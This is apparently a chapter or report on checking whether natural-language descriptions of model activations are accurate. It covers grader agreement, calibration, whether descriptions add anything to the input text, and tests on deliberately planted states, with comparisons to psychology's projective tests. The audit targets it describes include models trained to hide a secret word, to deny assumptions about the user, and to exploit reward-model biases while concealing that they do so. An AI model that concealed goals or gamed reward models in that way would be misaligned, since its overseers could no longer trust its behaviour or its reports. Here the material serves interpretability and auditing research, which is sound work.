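Published studies of activation descriptions do not always report whether graders agree. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* used one grader, Claude Opus 4.8, which split each description into claims and scored each claim from 0 to 1 for its truth about the text. The post does not report agreement with a second grader. Another grader might divide the sentences differently, give more partial credit (the instructions asked for leniency), or skip different claims as impossible to judge. Percentage agreement would be uninformative here because the grader found almost all claims false. Only 0.7% of one verbalizer's claims were plausible, and two graders who each approved a random 0.7% of claims would agree 98.6% of the time.

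Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, warn that model graders are noisy on open-ended answers. An evaluator can avoid the need for a grader by choosing a task with an exact answer, such as a secret word. Where that is impossible, a second grader should mark at least a sample of the descriptions, and the evaluator should report kappa or the ICC. The graders' marks have to be compared for each description, because two graders could both report a 60% success rate and disagree about which descriptions succeeded. Meyer and colleagues describe two scorers who each record three answers of one type and three of another, so their totals match, although they never give the same answer the same code.

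Averaging several graders' scores helps if their errors are independent. If each grader has reliability r, the average of k graders' scores has reliability k · r / [1 + (k − 1) · r], so averaging three graders with a reliability of .50 gives .75. Averaging three runs of the same model usually helps much less, because the runs tend to make the same mistakes.

### Agreement between repeated samples

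An evaluator can also ask one verbalizer the same question many times and count how often it gives the same answer. Torrielli and colleagues tested whether this count predicts if the answer is right. They used four Activation Oracles, built on Qwen and Gemma models with 8 to 27 billion parameters. The target models were secret-word models, for which the right answer is known. They ran 6,000 trials of each method on each oracle, one for every combination of 20 words, 100 prompts to the target model and three wordings of the question.

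Five ways of attaching a confidence to an answer were compared using two measures. The expected calibration error sorts answers into ten bins by confidence and averages the gap between the stated confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, giving more weight to fuller bins. A perfectly calibrated method scores 0. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Both measures are necessary, because a method that gave every answer a confidence of 40% would be perfectly calibrated if 40% of its answers were right, but its confidences would not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

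| Source of the confidence | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's probability for the word it wrote | 22–43% | .04–.26 | .67–.91 |
| Share of 20 sampled answers that agree | 22–43% | .06–.18 | .72–.89 |
| A number from 0 to 100 that the oracle writes | 22–43% | .56–.78 | .40–.53 |
| The model's probability for the label "very high" | 22–43% | .07–.43 | .64–.81 |
| The model's probabilities for a list of the 20 words | 53–65% | .08–.13 | .92–.96 |

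The ranges run from the lowest to the highest of the four oracles. Choosing from the list had the highest accuracy and AUROC on every oracle. The confidence numbers that the oracles wrote were useless. One oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and another gave higher numbers on average when it was wrong. In one pair of trials with the secret word "blue", an oracle reported 100% confidence in both a right and a wrong answer, while agreement among the samples was 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one.

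For free-text answers, Torrielli and colleagues recommend agreement among samples, because its worst calibration error across the four oracles was lower than the other free-text methods' worst errors. However, the probability of "very high" was better calibrated on both 27-billion-parameter models, and the probability of the written word was slightly better on Gemma-2-9B.

Agreement also depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how varied the answers are. On Gemma-2-9B, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.75 left accuracy between 20% and 22% but reduced the calibration error from 0.61 to 0.04. So "18 of 20 samples agreed" means little unless the evaluator has checked how often answers with that much agreement are correct at that temperature. Five secret words with known answers were enough to choose a reasonable temperature for the others.

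Bauer and colleagues used agreement between samples to filter answers on a similar secret-word task. Without the filter, 46.6% of answers were right. When they kept only answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed, 94.3% were right, but only 19.4% of the cases remained. By those figures, the filter also removed about three fifths of the right answers.

Disagreement, or agreement on a wrong answer, does not prove that the activation lacked the information. Nearly all of the wrong free-text answers in Torrielli's experiment named none of the 20 words; the oracles wrote "secret", "password" or "yes", or nothing at all. In those cases, choosing from the list found the right word between 32% and 48% of the time, compared with 5% for a random choice. But this method requires a list, which someone searching for an unknown hidden goal doesn't have. If the list omits the true answer, the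 probabilities of the wrong answers still add up to 100%.

The 6,000 trials are not fully independent, because each secret word appears in 300 of them. On Qwen3-8B, the most common sampled answer was right 83% of the time for "moon" and 12% for "rock". Torrielli and colleagues repeated the analysis on random selections of the words, and the main rankings almost always held. However, all four oracles used the same training recipe, and every answer was a single common word. An agreement rate calibrated on such answers may be badly calibrated for a paragraph about a model's intentions.

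### Agreement between separately trained verbalizers

Repeated samples from one verbalizer share its tendencies, so training a second verbalizer on the same target model gives a stronger test, especially if its training data encouraged different tendencies. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an experiment close to this, in which researchers trained two natural language autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B. They used the normal warm start for one, and for the other they told Claude to make every statement false.

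After reinforcement learning, the two reconstructed activations almost equally well, with FVEs of 0.70 and 0.68, but on 1,000 new texts, 7.6% of the claims from the normal version were plausible, compared with 0.7% from the other. An evaluator could not have picked the better verbalizer from the reconstruction score. A description that changes this much with the warm start also partly reflects the text Claude wrote for the warm start.

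When the researchers added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every warm-start description, the verbalizer stopped writing it within the first 12% of reinforcement learning. The sentence took up space and, because it never changed, could not help to distinguish one activation from another. False details that vary with the text can remain after training because they can help to make that distinction.

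The post does not measure how often the two verbalizers agreed, but it prints their descriptions of one activation, from an article about strength training that breaks off in "manual exer". Both descriptions correctly identify the fragment "exer" and the subject of exercise. They differ on whether the text is marketing for rehabilitation equipment or a book. Yet both mention rehabilitation, combining the upper and lower body, and exercising at home, none of which the passage mentions. The activation may have carried those associations, but both verbalizers started as copies of Qwen2.5-7B, so they might both add such details when describing any article about exercise.

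### Shared errors

Experts can agree on something false. Chapman and Chapman (1967) asked clinicians which features of human figure drawings went with which symptoms, and many said, for example, that suspicious patients draw unusual eyes. The Chapmans then showed students with no clinical training a set of drawings paired with symptoms so that no feature went with any symptom. The students reported seeing many of the same connections as the clinicians. In 1969 the Chapmans found a similar pattern with Rorschach signs that clinicians then used to identify homosexual men. Students reported connections for signs that were intuitive but invalid, and tended to miss less obvious signs that research had supported. The Chapmans called this illusory correlation. The clinicians agreed because they held the same ideas about eyes and suspicion as almost everyone else.

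Language models trained on similar text can share associations. If Qwen and Llama guessed independently and both guessed wrong, their tendency to guess "apple" would alone make them agree about 16% of the time. A model that grades descriptions may also share assumptions with the model that wrote the warm start, and in the autoencoder experiment Claude models did both. Shared assumptions matter less when the grader can check a claim against the text than when it has to judge whether a supposed plan sounds likely.

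A single verbalizer can also agree with itself perfectly for reasons unrelated to whether its answer is right. Torrielli and colleagues tried a sampling method that, at its strongest setting, favoured likely answers so heavily that all ten runs ended on the same one. Agreement was then 100% whether the answer was right or wrong. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles built on Qwen often answer "No" to yes-or-no questions regardless of what is asked. On a test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), one such oracle was right only 50% of the time. Its relative probabilities for "Yes" and "No" still separated the two kinds of case well (AUROC .83), so repeated answers of "No" would have hidden this information.

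### Measuring agreement on control trials

To separate agreement about the activation from a shared default, the evaluator should measure agreement on control trials too. One way is to compare pairs of descriptions of the same activation with pairs in which each description comes from a different text. Kappa's formula still works, with the measured agreement on mismatched pairs in place of the calculated chance agreement:

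(A_same − A_different) / (1 − A_different)

Suppose two verbalizers agree on 80% of claims about the same activation. If they also agree on 75% when one of them receives an activation from another text, the corrected agreement is (0.80 − 0.75) / (1 − 0.75) = 0.20, and most of their agreement does not depend on the activation. If they agree on only 10% of claims for the mismatched pairs, it is 0.78. If both always answer "No", they agree 100% of the time on both matched and mismatched pairs, and the formula is undefined because it divides by zero.

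The mismatched texts should again resemble the real one. For the strength-training article, the evaluator could give one verbalizer an activation from another article about exercise. If its description still includes rehabilitation and home equipment, the verbalizer probably produces those details by default when the subject is exercise.

Graders need a similar check, because kappa counts a shared mistake as agreement. If two graders each wrongly accept 10% of mismatched descriptions and their errors are independent, both will accept the same mismatched description in about 1% of cases. If both accept it in 8% of cases, they are mostly making the same mistakes, and adding a third grader of the same kind would not help much.

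A claim can still be good evidence when few samples agree on it. In the invented figures for the couplet, a mention of a rabbit was strong evidence of the plan, although it appeared in only 30% of descriptions when the plan was present. A filter that required eight of ten samples to agree would nearly always remove the rabbit, but would keep the claim that the text sets up a continuation, which provides almost no evidence. Comparing how often a claim appears in real and control trials is better than requiring it to appear in most samples.

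Agreement that clearly exceeds the control level is good evidence that the descriptions depend on the activation. The descriptions may still be consistently wrong, which we can detect only by comparing them with a known right answer. The verbalizers may also agree because they both recovered the input text from the activation and drew the same conclusion from it, as a reader of the text could have done.

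## Testing whether the description adds to the text

An auditor who already has the input text learns nothing new from a description that only restates it. Such a description would still pass most of the checks covered so far, because it differs from what the verbalizer generates for a random vector or for another input's activation.

In psychology, a test's incremental validity is what it adds to the information already available. Hunsley and Meyer, in *The Incremental Validity of Psychological Testing and Assessment*, credit the concept to Sechrest, who argued in 1963 that a test meant for practical use must not only beat chance but also improve on predictions from information that psychologists collect anyway. At a minimum, Sechrest wanted it to add something to a brief case history, simple biographical facts and a short interview, and ideally to cheaper tests as well. For activation descriptions,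 the equivalent of the case history is the input text, and the equivalent of the interview is asking the target model directly.

### Two measures of the gain

The usual measure comes from regression. The evaluator predicts the state from the text alone, then from the text and the description together, and compares the share of variation that each prediction accounts for:

ΔR² = R²(text and description) − R²(text alone)

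Suppose a score based on the text and a score based on the description each correlate .60 with the state. Either score alone accounts for 36% of the variation. Together they account for 2r² / (1 + c), where r is .60 and c is the correlation between the two scores. If c is .30, the total is 55% and the description adds 19 percentage points. If c is .90, the total is 38% and the description adds only 2 points, although its own correlation with the state is still .60. This calculation attributes the variation that both scores explain to the text, which is appropriate because the evaluator had the text first.

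For states that are categories, such as a secret word, mutual information is more convenient:

I(S; D | X) = H(S | X) − H(S | X, D)

S is the state, D is the description and X is the input text. H(S | X) is the uncertainty about the state after reading the text, and H(S | X, D) is the uncertainty after reading the description too. If twenty secret-word models are given the same prompt, the prompt leaves log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, of uncertainty about which word a model is hiding, and a perfect description removes all of it. If the state is the language of the prompt, the text leaves no uncertainty, so no description can add anything.

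Taken literally, this formula has an awkward consequence. A model computes its activations from the text by fixed arithmetic, so someone who had the text and the model's weights, and could follow the computation, would learn nothing from any description. Nobody can follow it in practice. The evaluator therefore has to measure the gain for a particular reader, who may be a person or another model:

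gain = average of [log q(s | x, d) − log q(s | x)]

where q is the probability that the reader gives to the true state s, with and without the description d. Unlike mutual information, this gain can be negative, because a bad description can mislead a reader who would have done better with the text alone.

The reader has to be good, because noise in the baseline can produce spurious incremental validity, as *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) shows. For example, suppose the text score and the description score both measure one feature of the text, each with a reliability of .70 and independent errors, and that this feature correlates .60 with the state. The text score alone accounts for 25% of the variation, and the two scores together account for 30%. The description seems to add something only because averaging two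 noisy measurements of the same feature reduces the noise. Collecting more data makes the mistake more likely, since even a small spurious gain becomes statistically significant in a large sample. In some of the paper's simulations, the rate of false findings approached 100%.

### What projective tests added

Psychologists often tested incremental validity by giving clinicians more and more information about a person and checking whether their judgements improved. Lilienfeld and colleagues describe a 1975 experiment in which clinical psychologists had to tell psychiatric patients from nurses. The psychologists were right 57% of the time with the TAT alone, 88% with the MMPI alone, and 80% with both, so adding the TAT to the MMPI made their judgements less accurate.

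Psychologists also almost never became more accurate when they received Rorschach results in addition to biographical facts or other test results, and in several studies they became less accurate. The test takes two to three hours to give, score and interpret. Many of these studies may not have used Exner's Comprehensive System, but at least one that did had the same result.

An apparent gain can also come from information missing from the baseline. In a 1964 study, clinicians described people's personalities more accurately when they had stories the people had told for the Thematic Apperception Test as well as demographic facts. But the demographic facts did not include whether someone was a psychiatric patient. The clinicians may have inferred this from the stories and then listed traits that most patients share, in which case one line in the case file stating that a person was a patient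 would have helped as much.

Hunsley and Meyer cite a 1984 review by Garb, which found that biographical data and the MMPI did improve judgements of adults' psychological functioning in certain settings, but that results for the Rorschach and TAT were inconsistent. Adding a videotape of an interview to its transcript did not help.

When researchers combined scores by formula instead of relying on clinicians, a few Rorschach scores improved predictions. Adding a measure of thought disorder to a clinical interview helped predict later psychotic symptoms, and adding a prognostic scale to intelligence and an MMPI scale helped predict the outcome of treatment. By 2000, independent researchers had replicated only the finding about the prognostic scale. Other gains were tiny. Adding the Rorschach's depression index to MMPI scores raised the correlation with a diagnosis of depression from .33 to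 .35, a gain of 1.4 percentage points of variance. In the only comparable study of the TAT, adding the test to an interview gained between 0 and 2 points. Nobody had tested the great majority of Rorschach scores in this way.

Hunsley and Bailey (2001), in *Whither the Rorschach?*, also concluded that the test adds little to commonly available clinical data. They examined five studies that Viglione, a defender of the Rorschach, had cited as evidence that it improves clinical judgement. In one, expert clinicians identified adolescents with schizophrenia from their unscored answers to the inkblots. The answers probably did carry information about the patients, but Hunsley and Bailey suspected that the transcript of an ordinary interview would have worked as well, because people with schizophrenia often make bizarre or unusual statements in any setting.

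Hunsley and Bailey also asked for a more practical measure than a correlation. They wanted to know how the numbers of true and false positives change when a psychologist adds the test. An evaluator of descriptions can count the same thing. If reading the descriptions corrects ten verdicts and makes ten others wrong, overall accuracy is unchanged even though the descriptions influenced the reader.

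### The best case for projective tests

The best evidence that a projective method adds something concerns motives. David McClelland argued that the stories people tell about pictures reveal implicit motives, which people are not aware of, whereas questionnaires reveal the motives people attribute to themselves. If so, the two measures should hardly correlate. Story scores should better predict what people do over the long run when left to themselves, such as how far they get in a career, while questionnaires should better predict behaviour in highly structured situations, such as a laboratory task.

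Spangler pooled 105 studies in 1992 to test this for the need for achievement. Lilienfeld and colleagues report these average correlations:

| Outcome | Picture stories | Questionnaires |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run achievement, such as income and occupational success | .22 | .13 |
| Performance under structured conditions, such as school grades | .19 | .15 |

The two kinds of measure correlated only .09 with each other. If we treat these averages as if they came from one sample, the questionnaire accounts for 1.7% of the variation in long-run achievement, and adding picture stories raises this to 6.1%. The gain is small in absolute terms, but it more than triples the variation explained.

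The results fit McClelland's theory only in part, since the stories did slightly better on both kinds of outcome. A more serious problem is that Spangler's analysis did not take intelligence into account, although intelligence correlates with scores for the need for achievement and with income and occupational success. Lilienfeld, Wood and Garb wrote in their reply to Woike and McAdams that there was relatively little evidence that the stories add anything once intelligence is known. So the stories clearly add to a questionnaire but may not add to an intelligence test. Hunsley and Bailey point out that none of this applies to the Rorschach, whose scores had an average correlation of .03 with other projective tests in one review.

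### Answering from the text alone

Li and colleagues ran the equivalent test on activation descriptions, using six sets of factual questions that earlier researchers had used to evaluate verbalizers. For instance, the target model reads a passage that mentions the New Zealand fifty-cent coin, and the question is which currency the country uses. They compared untrained patching, a verbalizer trained by the LatentQA method, and the same underlying model given the passage and the question as text instead of an activation.

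On Llama-3.1-8B, the model that read the text was right 64% of the time on average, the trained verbalizer 64% and untrained patching 38%. On Ministral-8B, another model of the same size, the figures were 68%, 61% and 27%. The patching figure for Llama is unstable. It rose to 49% when the researchers reran the same trials in a different order.

The verbalizer could still have added something even though the averages are equal, because two methods can each be right 64% of the time on different questions. A reader with both would then do better than a reader with either. Hunsley and Meyer describe such a case, in which two MMPI scales for antisocial behaviour overlapped heavily but each improved on the other for some purposes. Li and colleagues did not test a reader who had both the text and the description.

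The averages also give a set of 36 questions about food the same weight as a set of 1,344 about athletes. On Llama, the trained verbalizer did significantly better than the text reader on both sets about athletes, and it leads by roughly 71% to 66% when every question counts equally. But this lead may come from the scoring, which looked for the answer in the first 20 tokens. The verbalizer had been trained to answer briefly, while the text reader tended to write longer replies that could run past the limit.

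### Recovering the text from the activation

Text inversion is one possible explanation for how a verbalizer that never sees the passage does as well as a model that reads it. The verbalizer would recover the passage from the activations and answer as any reader would. To test whether the activations contain enough of the text for this, Li and colleagues trained a separate model on 8.8 million web passages to reconstruct a text from its activations at layer 15. They then gave the reconstructions and the questions to an ordinary model.

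| Question about | Original text | Trained verbalizer | Reconstructed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A country's currency | 82% | 79% | 82% |
| A food's country of origin | 58% | 45% | 59% |
| An athlete's position | 59% | 66% | 58% |
| An athlete's sport | 76% | 84% | 76% |
| A product's maker | 67% | 67% | 68% |
| A star's constellation | 43% | 41% | 42% |

Reconstructions from the activations for every token matched the original text almost word for word, and answers based on them were as good as answers based on the original. Reconstructions from a single activation kept the general structure of the passage but often lost important words. Answers based on the best of these were still correct about 31% of the time on average, compared with 10% for patching the same activation into a single layer.

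This result shows that text inversion could explain the verbalizer's success on these questions. But the verbalizer might instead read "dollar" from the activation without recovering the sentence about the coin. Questions that can be answered this well from a reconstruction don't distinguish between the two possibilities.

### Facts that only the target knows

To test whether a verbalizer can report the target's knowledge, the researchers needed facts that were in neither the text nor the verbalizer. They invented 72 people, each with a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, board game and kind of music, and trained target models on 500 biographies and interviews per person. The target then read only "My name is" and the name, and the verbalizer had to give that person's country and favourites.

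In the first of three versions, the attributes suited the names, so Mohammad Aziz came from Pakistan and liked cricket. In the second, the researchers shuffled the attributes, so the same man came from France and liked skiing. In the third, everything was made up: Gravos Brixuna came from Veloria and played Zephyrball. The table gives the results for Llama, averaged over the six attributes.

| What the target had learned | Text alone | Untrained patching | Trained verbalizer |
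|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes that suit the names | 15% | 23% | 33% |
| Shuffled attributes | 1% | 12% | 4% |
| Shuffled attributes, with answers scored against the original ones | not reported | 24% | 40% |
| Made-up names and attributes | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The second and third rows show that the trained verbalizer was mostly guessing from the names, even though its accuracy in the first row, more than twice the text reader's, looks like incremental validity. When the target had learned that Mohammad Aziz was French, the verbalizer still tended to answer Pakistan. For countries alone, its answers matched the original facts 94% of the time and the shuffled ones 3%.

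The apparent gain was even more misleading on Ministral. With the original attributes, the trained verbalizer named the right country every time, compared with 3% for the text reader, which often refused to answer or ran past the 20-token limit. With the attributes shuffled, the verbalizer got 1% right. An evaluator who ran only the first version would have reported a gain of 97 percentage points, nearly all of it due to a bad baseline.

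Untrained patching still scored 12% on the shuffled attributes, and did best on sports and board games. It had 32 chances per question, one for each layer, and there are few popular sports to guess from. When Li and colleagues asked an ordinary model the same questions 32 times without any activation, it did almost as well.

The zeros in the last row are harder to interpret. The target had learned the made-up facts, because it correctly completed between 50% and 92% of sentences about these people, depending on the attribute. But it may have retrieved the facts only when a sentence required them. If the activation for "My name is Gravos Brixuna" didn't contain Veloria, no verbalizer could have found it there.

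Li and colleagues then tried giving the verbalizer some of the knowledge. They invented 200 people, with at most ten possible values for each attribute. They taught the target about all 200 and the verbalizer about 160, then tested on the other 40. For comparison, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts an attribute directly from the activation. On average, the trained verbalizer was now right 24% of the time, the probe 25%, and patching 35%. With at most ten values, guessing would be right at least 10% of the time, and more often if some values were common.

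Li and colleagues also gave this verbalizer activations from an ordinary Llama that had not been trained on the made-up people. The trained verbalizer was still right 27% of the time and patching was right 37% of the time, slightly more than when the target had been trained on the facts. Accuracy should have collapsed if the answers had come from the target. Li and colleagues conclude that they came from the verbalizer's own knowledge. Some of the correct answers may have been lucky guesses among familiar values, but those would not have depended on the target either.

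The probe's modest score could mean that the activations contained little information about the attributes, or that 160 people were too few for the probe to learn from, since each activation has 4,096 numbers. If the probe had clearly succeeded where the verbalizer failed, that would have been good evidence that the activations contained the information and the verbalizer missed it.

### How far these results reach

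The experiments used models with about 8 billion parameters, and the main experiments used short factual questions. Larger verbalizers, or ones with more varied training, may do better, and the secret-word results show that some can report a fact that is absent from both the prompt and their own weights. Li and colleagues showed that several tests could not establish that descriptions add to the text, although earlier researchers had treated them as evidence that they do, but this does not mean that descriptions never add anything.

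Reading the text back is sometimes useful. It is what the evaluator wants for claim (a), that a description reports what the target read. An auditor may have the stored activations but not the conversations they came from. Even an auditor who has the text may want to know how much of a long document can still be recovered at a certain layer and token, which reading the document can't show. Li and colleagues accept this use and describe the older question sets as a way to find out whether the model has discarded information about its input.

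### Reconstructing the text first

If a verbalizer may be recovering the input text, one option is to have it write that text out. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) use two models to do this in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*. The first receives the activation of the text's last token and reconstructs the text without seeing any question. The second receives only the reconstruction and answers questions about it. An auditor can read the reconstruction to see what the answer was based on.

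The first model begins by learning to reproduce texts of up to 64 tokens word for word. This gives every word equal importance, so the researchers added a second stage of training. The model writes eight reconstructions of each text, and another model tries to use each one to answer a question about the gist and a question about a detail. Each reconstruction's score combines the quality of these answers with how many names and numbers match the original. Training then makes the first model more likely to write high-scoring reconstructions than low-scoring ones.

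On activations from Llama-3.1-8B, the answers scored 0.46 out of 1 before this second stage and 0.61 after four rounds of it. The best verbalizer that answers questions directly from the activation scored 0.49. Using Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model from another family, as the reconstructor gave 0.62. By contrast, Li and colleagues had little success across families. When they gave Llama's activations to a Ministral verbalizer, it said, for example, that paella came from Japan, and it was right only 8% of the time on average.

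The largest difference was in invented details. Zhao and colleagues tested the methods on 250 one-sentence summaries of patients' medical notes, each with a name, age, sex, complaint and one other finding. They also had a model answer with no text, as a floor, and with the original text, as a ceiling.

| Measure | No text | Direct question-answering | Reconstruction after four rounds | Original text |
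|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct name | 0% | 1–9% | 3% | 100% |
| Invented name | 0% | 87–99% | 10% | 0% |
| Correct sex | 70% | 99–100% | 70% | 100% |
| Score for the main complaint | .11 | .46–.52 | .51 | .99 |

Both approaches nearly always failed to recover the name. The direct verbalizers made one up, whereas the reconstructions usually left it out, which is far less likely to mislead an auditor. But the extra training made the method worse at identifying the patient's sex. It had been right 96% of the time before the training, and after four rounds it did no better than a model given no text. The reconstructions also became repetitive. In 28% of them, at least half of the four-word sequences were repeats.

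Two features of the evaluation may make the method look better than it is. The model that scored reconstructions during training also graded the main test, though a different model graded the medical summaries. The second model can also fill gaps from its own knowledge, so the separation is incomplete. The floor estimates how much that knowledge contributes, which was a lot for the patient's sex.

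The original text beat every method on every measure except the patient's sex, where some direct verbalizers matched it. The reconstructor is meant to recover text, so this result doesn't count against it, but an auditor who already has the text has little reason to use it. It is also poorly suited to testing claim (b), that the target knows or infers something beyond the text. Its training penalizes anything in a reconstruction that isn't in the original, so if the target had added Alice's country to its activation, the reconstructor would learn to leave it out.

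### Which baselines to run, and in what order

The baselines that are easiest to run come first, because a description that fails one usually doesn't need testing against the next. Each baseline should be allowed as many attempts and as long an answer as the verbalizer, and the same grader should mark both.

| Compare the description with | If it does no better | If it does better |
|---|---|---|
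| An answer from the question alone | It is no evidence about the activation | The activation carried some information |
| An answer from the full input text | It supports claim (a) at most | It may contain something beyond the text, or the text reader may be weak |
| The target's own answer to a direct question | The auditor could have asked | The information is privileged in Li and colleagues' sense, if it comes from the target |
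| A description of the same text from a target that lacks the knowledge | The answer comes from the text or the verbalizer | The answer depends on the target, which supports claim (b) |

The text reader in the second row should have at least as much knowledge as the verbalizer. Otherwise a description might add Alice's country to the text only because the verbalizer's training covered her and the reader's didn't. The verbalizer's original model is the obvious choice of reader, and the evaluator should also run a stronger model on the text. If the original model refuses or rambles, as Ministral did, the evaluator has to fix the prompt before drawing conclusions.

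When the description seems more useful than the text, or about as useful, the evaluator should also give one reader both and measure the gain over the text alone. The control is the text with a description of some other activation, since any extra paragraph may prompt a reader to think harder or answer more boldly. The evaluator should report how many answers changed from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong, to show whether the descriptions also make some answers worse.

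Reconstructing the text from the activation is useful in two situations. The first is when the description does only as well as the text reader. If the reconstruction also does as well, text inversion is enough to explain the description's performance. The second is when the auditor doesn't have the original text and has to use the reconstruction as the baseline. A description that beats the reconstruction is weaker evidence than one that beats the original text, because the reconstructor may have missed something that the verbalizer recovered.

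The test in the last row of the table is the most demanding, and the only one that separates the target's knowledge from the verbalizer's. It requires two targets that are given the same text but have different knowledge, such as Li and colleagues' original and shuffled models. The verbalizer must answer correctly for both, because one that always answers "Pakistan" will be correct for one of them. Passing this test doesn't support claim (c), that the knowledge drives the target's behaviour. Supporting that claim requires an intervention.

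For the couplet about the carrot, an even simpler baseline is to let Claude Opus 4.6 write the next line, which reveals "rabbit" without using an activation. The description could add only that the model already represented "rabbit" at the line break. Testing that requires the fine-tuned copy proposed earlier, which ends the couplet with a different word.

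## Testing on states planted in advance

Planting information in the target model is the most reliable way to ensure that it contains information the verbalizer lacks. Researchers then know the right answer before they read any description, so they can count correct descriptions instead of judging which ones sound plausible.

### Criterion validity

A test has criterion validity when it agrees with its criterion, but research on projective tests had few good criteria. For instance, to find out whether drawings reveal sexual abuse, psychologists compared children known to have been abused with other children, some of whom may have suffered undiscovered abuse. A drawing feature that did indicate abuse could then seem uninformative because the criterion had misclassified some of the children.

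The choice of criterion can also change the verdict. Mihura, Meyer and colleagues (2013), in *The Validity of Individual Rorschach Variables*, pooled published studies of the main scores in Exner's Comprehensive System. The scores had an average correlation of .27 with outside criteria, such as diagnoses and observers' ratings, but only .08 with what people reported about themselves. The .08 is weak support for any argument that the Rorschach measures things people don't know or won't say about themselves, because a useless test would also fail to match self-reports. Such an argument depends on the .27, which may be too high because it comes from published studies.

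Self-report can be an even worse criterion for a language model. In one planted-state design, researchers train a model to give answers that suit either a man or a woman, and to deny knowing the user's gender. If an evaluator judged descriptions against the model's denial, every correct description would count as an error.

A planted fact is a better criterion, but planting it does not guarantee that a given activation contains it. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented biographies. The models answered more than 80% of open-ended questions about these people correctly, but did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts. If a verbalizer fails on such a model, the reason may be that the target model's activation did not contain the fact.

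### How the designs rule out text inversion

| Design | What the researchers plant | What the prompt contains |
|---|---|---|
| Secret word | A word that the model hints at and never says | A request to reveal the word |
| User's gender | An assumption about the user that the model denies having | Nothing about gender |
| Encoded instruction | A habit of obeying coded instructions without revealing them | The instruction in code |
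| Invented biography | Facts about a person who does not exist | The person's name |
| Hidden goal | A concealed reason for odd behaviour | An ordinary request, such as one for a recipe |

In four of these designs, a verbalizer that recovered the prompt perfectly would still have to guess the answer. The encoded instruction, however, uses base64, a public encoding that anyone can reverse, although Karvonen and colleagues write that nobody could recover any of their secrets from the prompt alone. A verbalizer that recovered the string might decode it, so success on this task is weaker evidence.

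Text inversion also becomes possible again if the activations come from the target's reply. For example, if a secret-word model has just hinted that its word grows on trees and falls in autumn, a verbalizer could recover that hint from the activations and guess "leaf" without detecting any hidden state.

### What verbalizers recovered

Karvonen and colleagues avoided that problem by using activations from the prompt. Their Activation Oracle named the secret word in 21% of trials, compared with 4% for the best of the other interpretability methods and at most about 5% for a fixed default answer. For encoded instructions, the oracle scored 59% and the best alternative 52%. The best method based on prompting alone was to have the target continue a user's message that began "The secret is". The oracle matched or beat this method on two of the three secret-keeping tasks and did worse on the third.

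On the invented biographies, oracles for the open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for untrained patching. The attributes were not ones you would expect from the names, so guessing from a name would seldom have helped. Li and colleagues had less clear success with an earlier kind of verbalizer. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%, but versions with less varied training did about as well, so the extra training data probably doesn't explain the higher score.

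Another way to exclude the text is to subtract it. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran the same prompt x through a fine-tuned model and the original, and gave the verbalizer the difference between their activations:

Δ(x) = h(x; fine-tuned) − h(x; original)

Much of what both models derive from the prompt should cancel out, leaving mainly what the fine-tuning changed. With neutral prompts, NLAs recovered the secret word for most of the secret-word models. The researchers also checked how often the descriptions of each model mentioned the other models' words. "Book" turned up for every model, as did "song" to a lesser extent, so their high hit rates partly reflect a default answer.

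They then trained the verbalizers further on six secret-word models, with a bonus for naming the right word. On seven other models, the rate at which Qwen2.5-7B's verbalizer mentioned the right word rose from 9.2% to 35.8%, while mentions of wrong words mostly stayed below 2%. This is good evidence that the verbalizer learned to read the differences rather than to mention common nouns more often. The gain for Gemma-3-12B was much smaller, from 5.9% to 10.0%.

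The same approach was less successful with a broader trait. An auditing agent had to work out what was wrong with three models that researchers had fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports. On a scale from 1 to 5, the agent averaged 2.67 with an NLA, 3.18 with an Activation Oracle and 3.55 with an older method that combines untrained patching and steering. An agent that could only question the models averaged 1.80. The NLA's stock phrases about genre and format appeared in nearly every description, and the agent often took them for the main finding.

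### Auditing a model with a hidden goal

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested an NLA in a complete audit. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained on documents about the fictitious study mentioned earlier. The study lists 52 preferences that reward models (models that score answers during training) supposedly share, such as one for recipes that include chocolate. Further training taught the target to act on 47 of these preferences and hide that it was doing so. The auditing agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, succeeded if it established that the target knew it was exploiting known flaws in reward models.

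Agents with the NLA could win without seeing any of the target's training data, which earlier tools had not reliably made possible. A typical winning agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, and found descriptions of it as a known reward-model bias. A sparse autoencoder trained on the same generic data as the NLA did not reliably help. The NLA didn't help when the agent could search only the early training documents, because a simple search found the study almost immediately. The NLA also did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that agents found, and was mainly useful for connecting a behaviour to its cause.

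Text inversion alone cannot explain this, since a request for an omelette recipe does not mention reward models. But the description may have come from information about the study in the verbalizer's own weights. To test this, the researchers could give the verbalizer activations from an ordinary Claude Haiku 3.5 responding to the same request. If the verbalizer still described the chocolate as a reward-model bias, the description would be poor evidence about the target.

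### A verbalizer that misses its own target's secret

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on the original model. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training an oracle on the model it will audit can make it worse. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words and trained a separate oracle on each copy's activations. The oracles all started from Qwen3-8B and had the same training questions. The table shows how often the oracles identified the word hidden by models that readily gave hints.

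| The oracle had learned from | Exact word | Exact word or a close association |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

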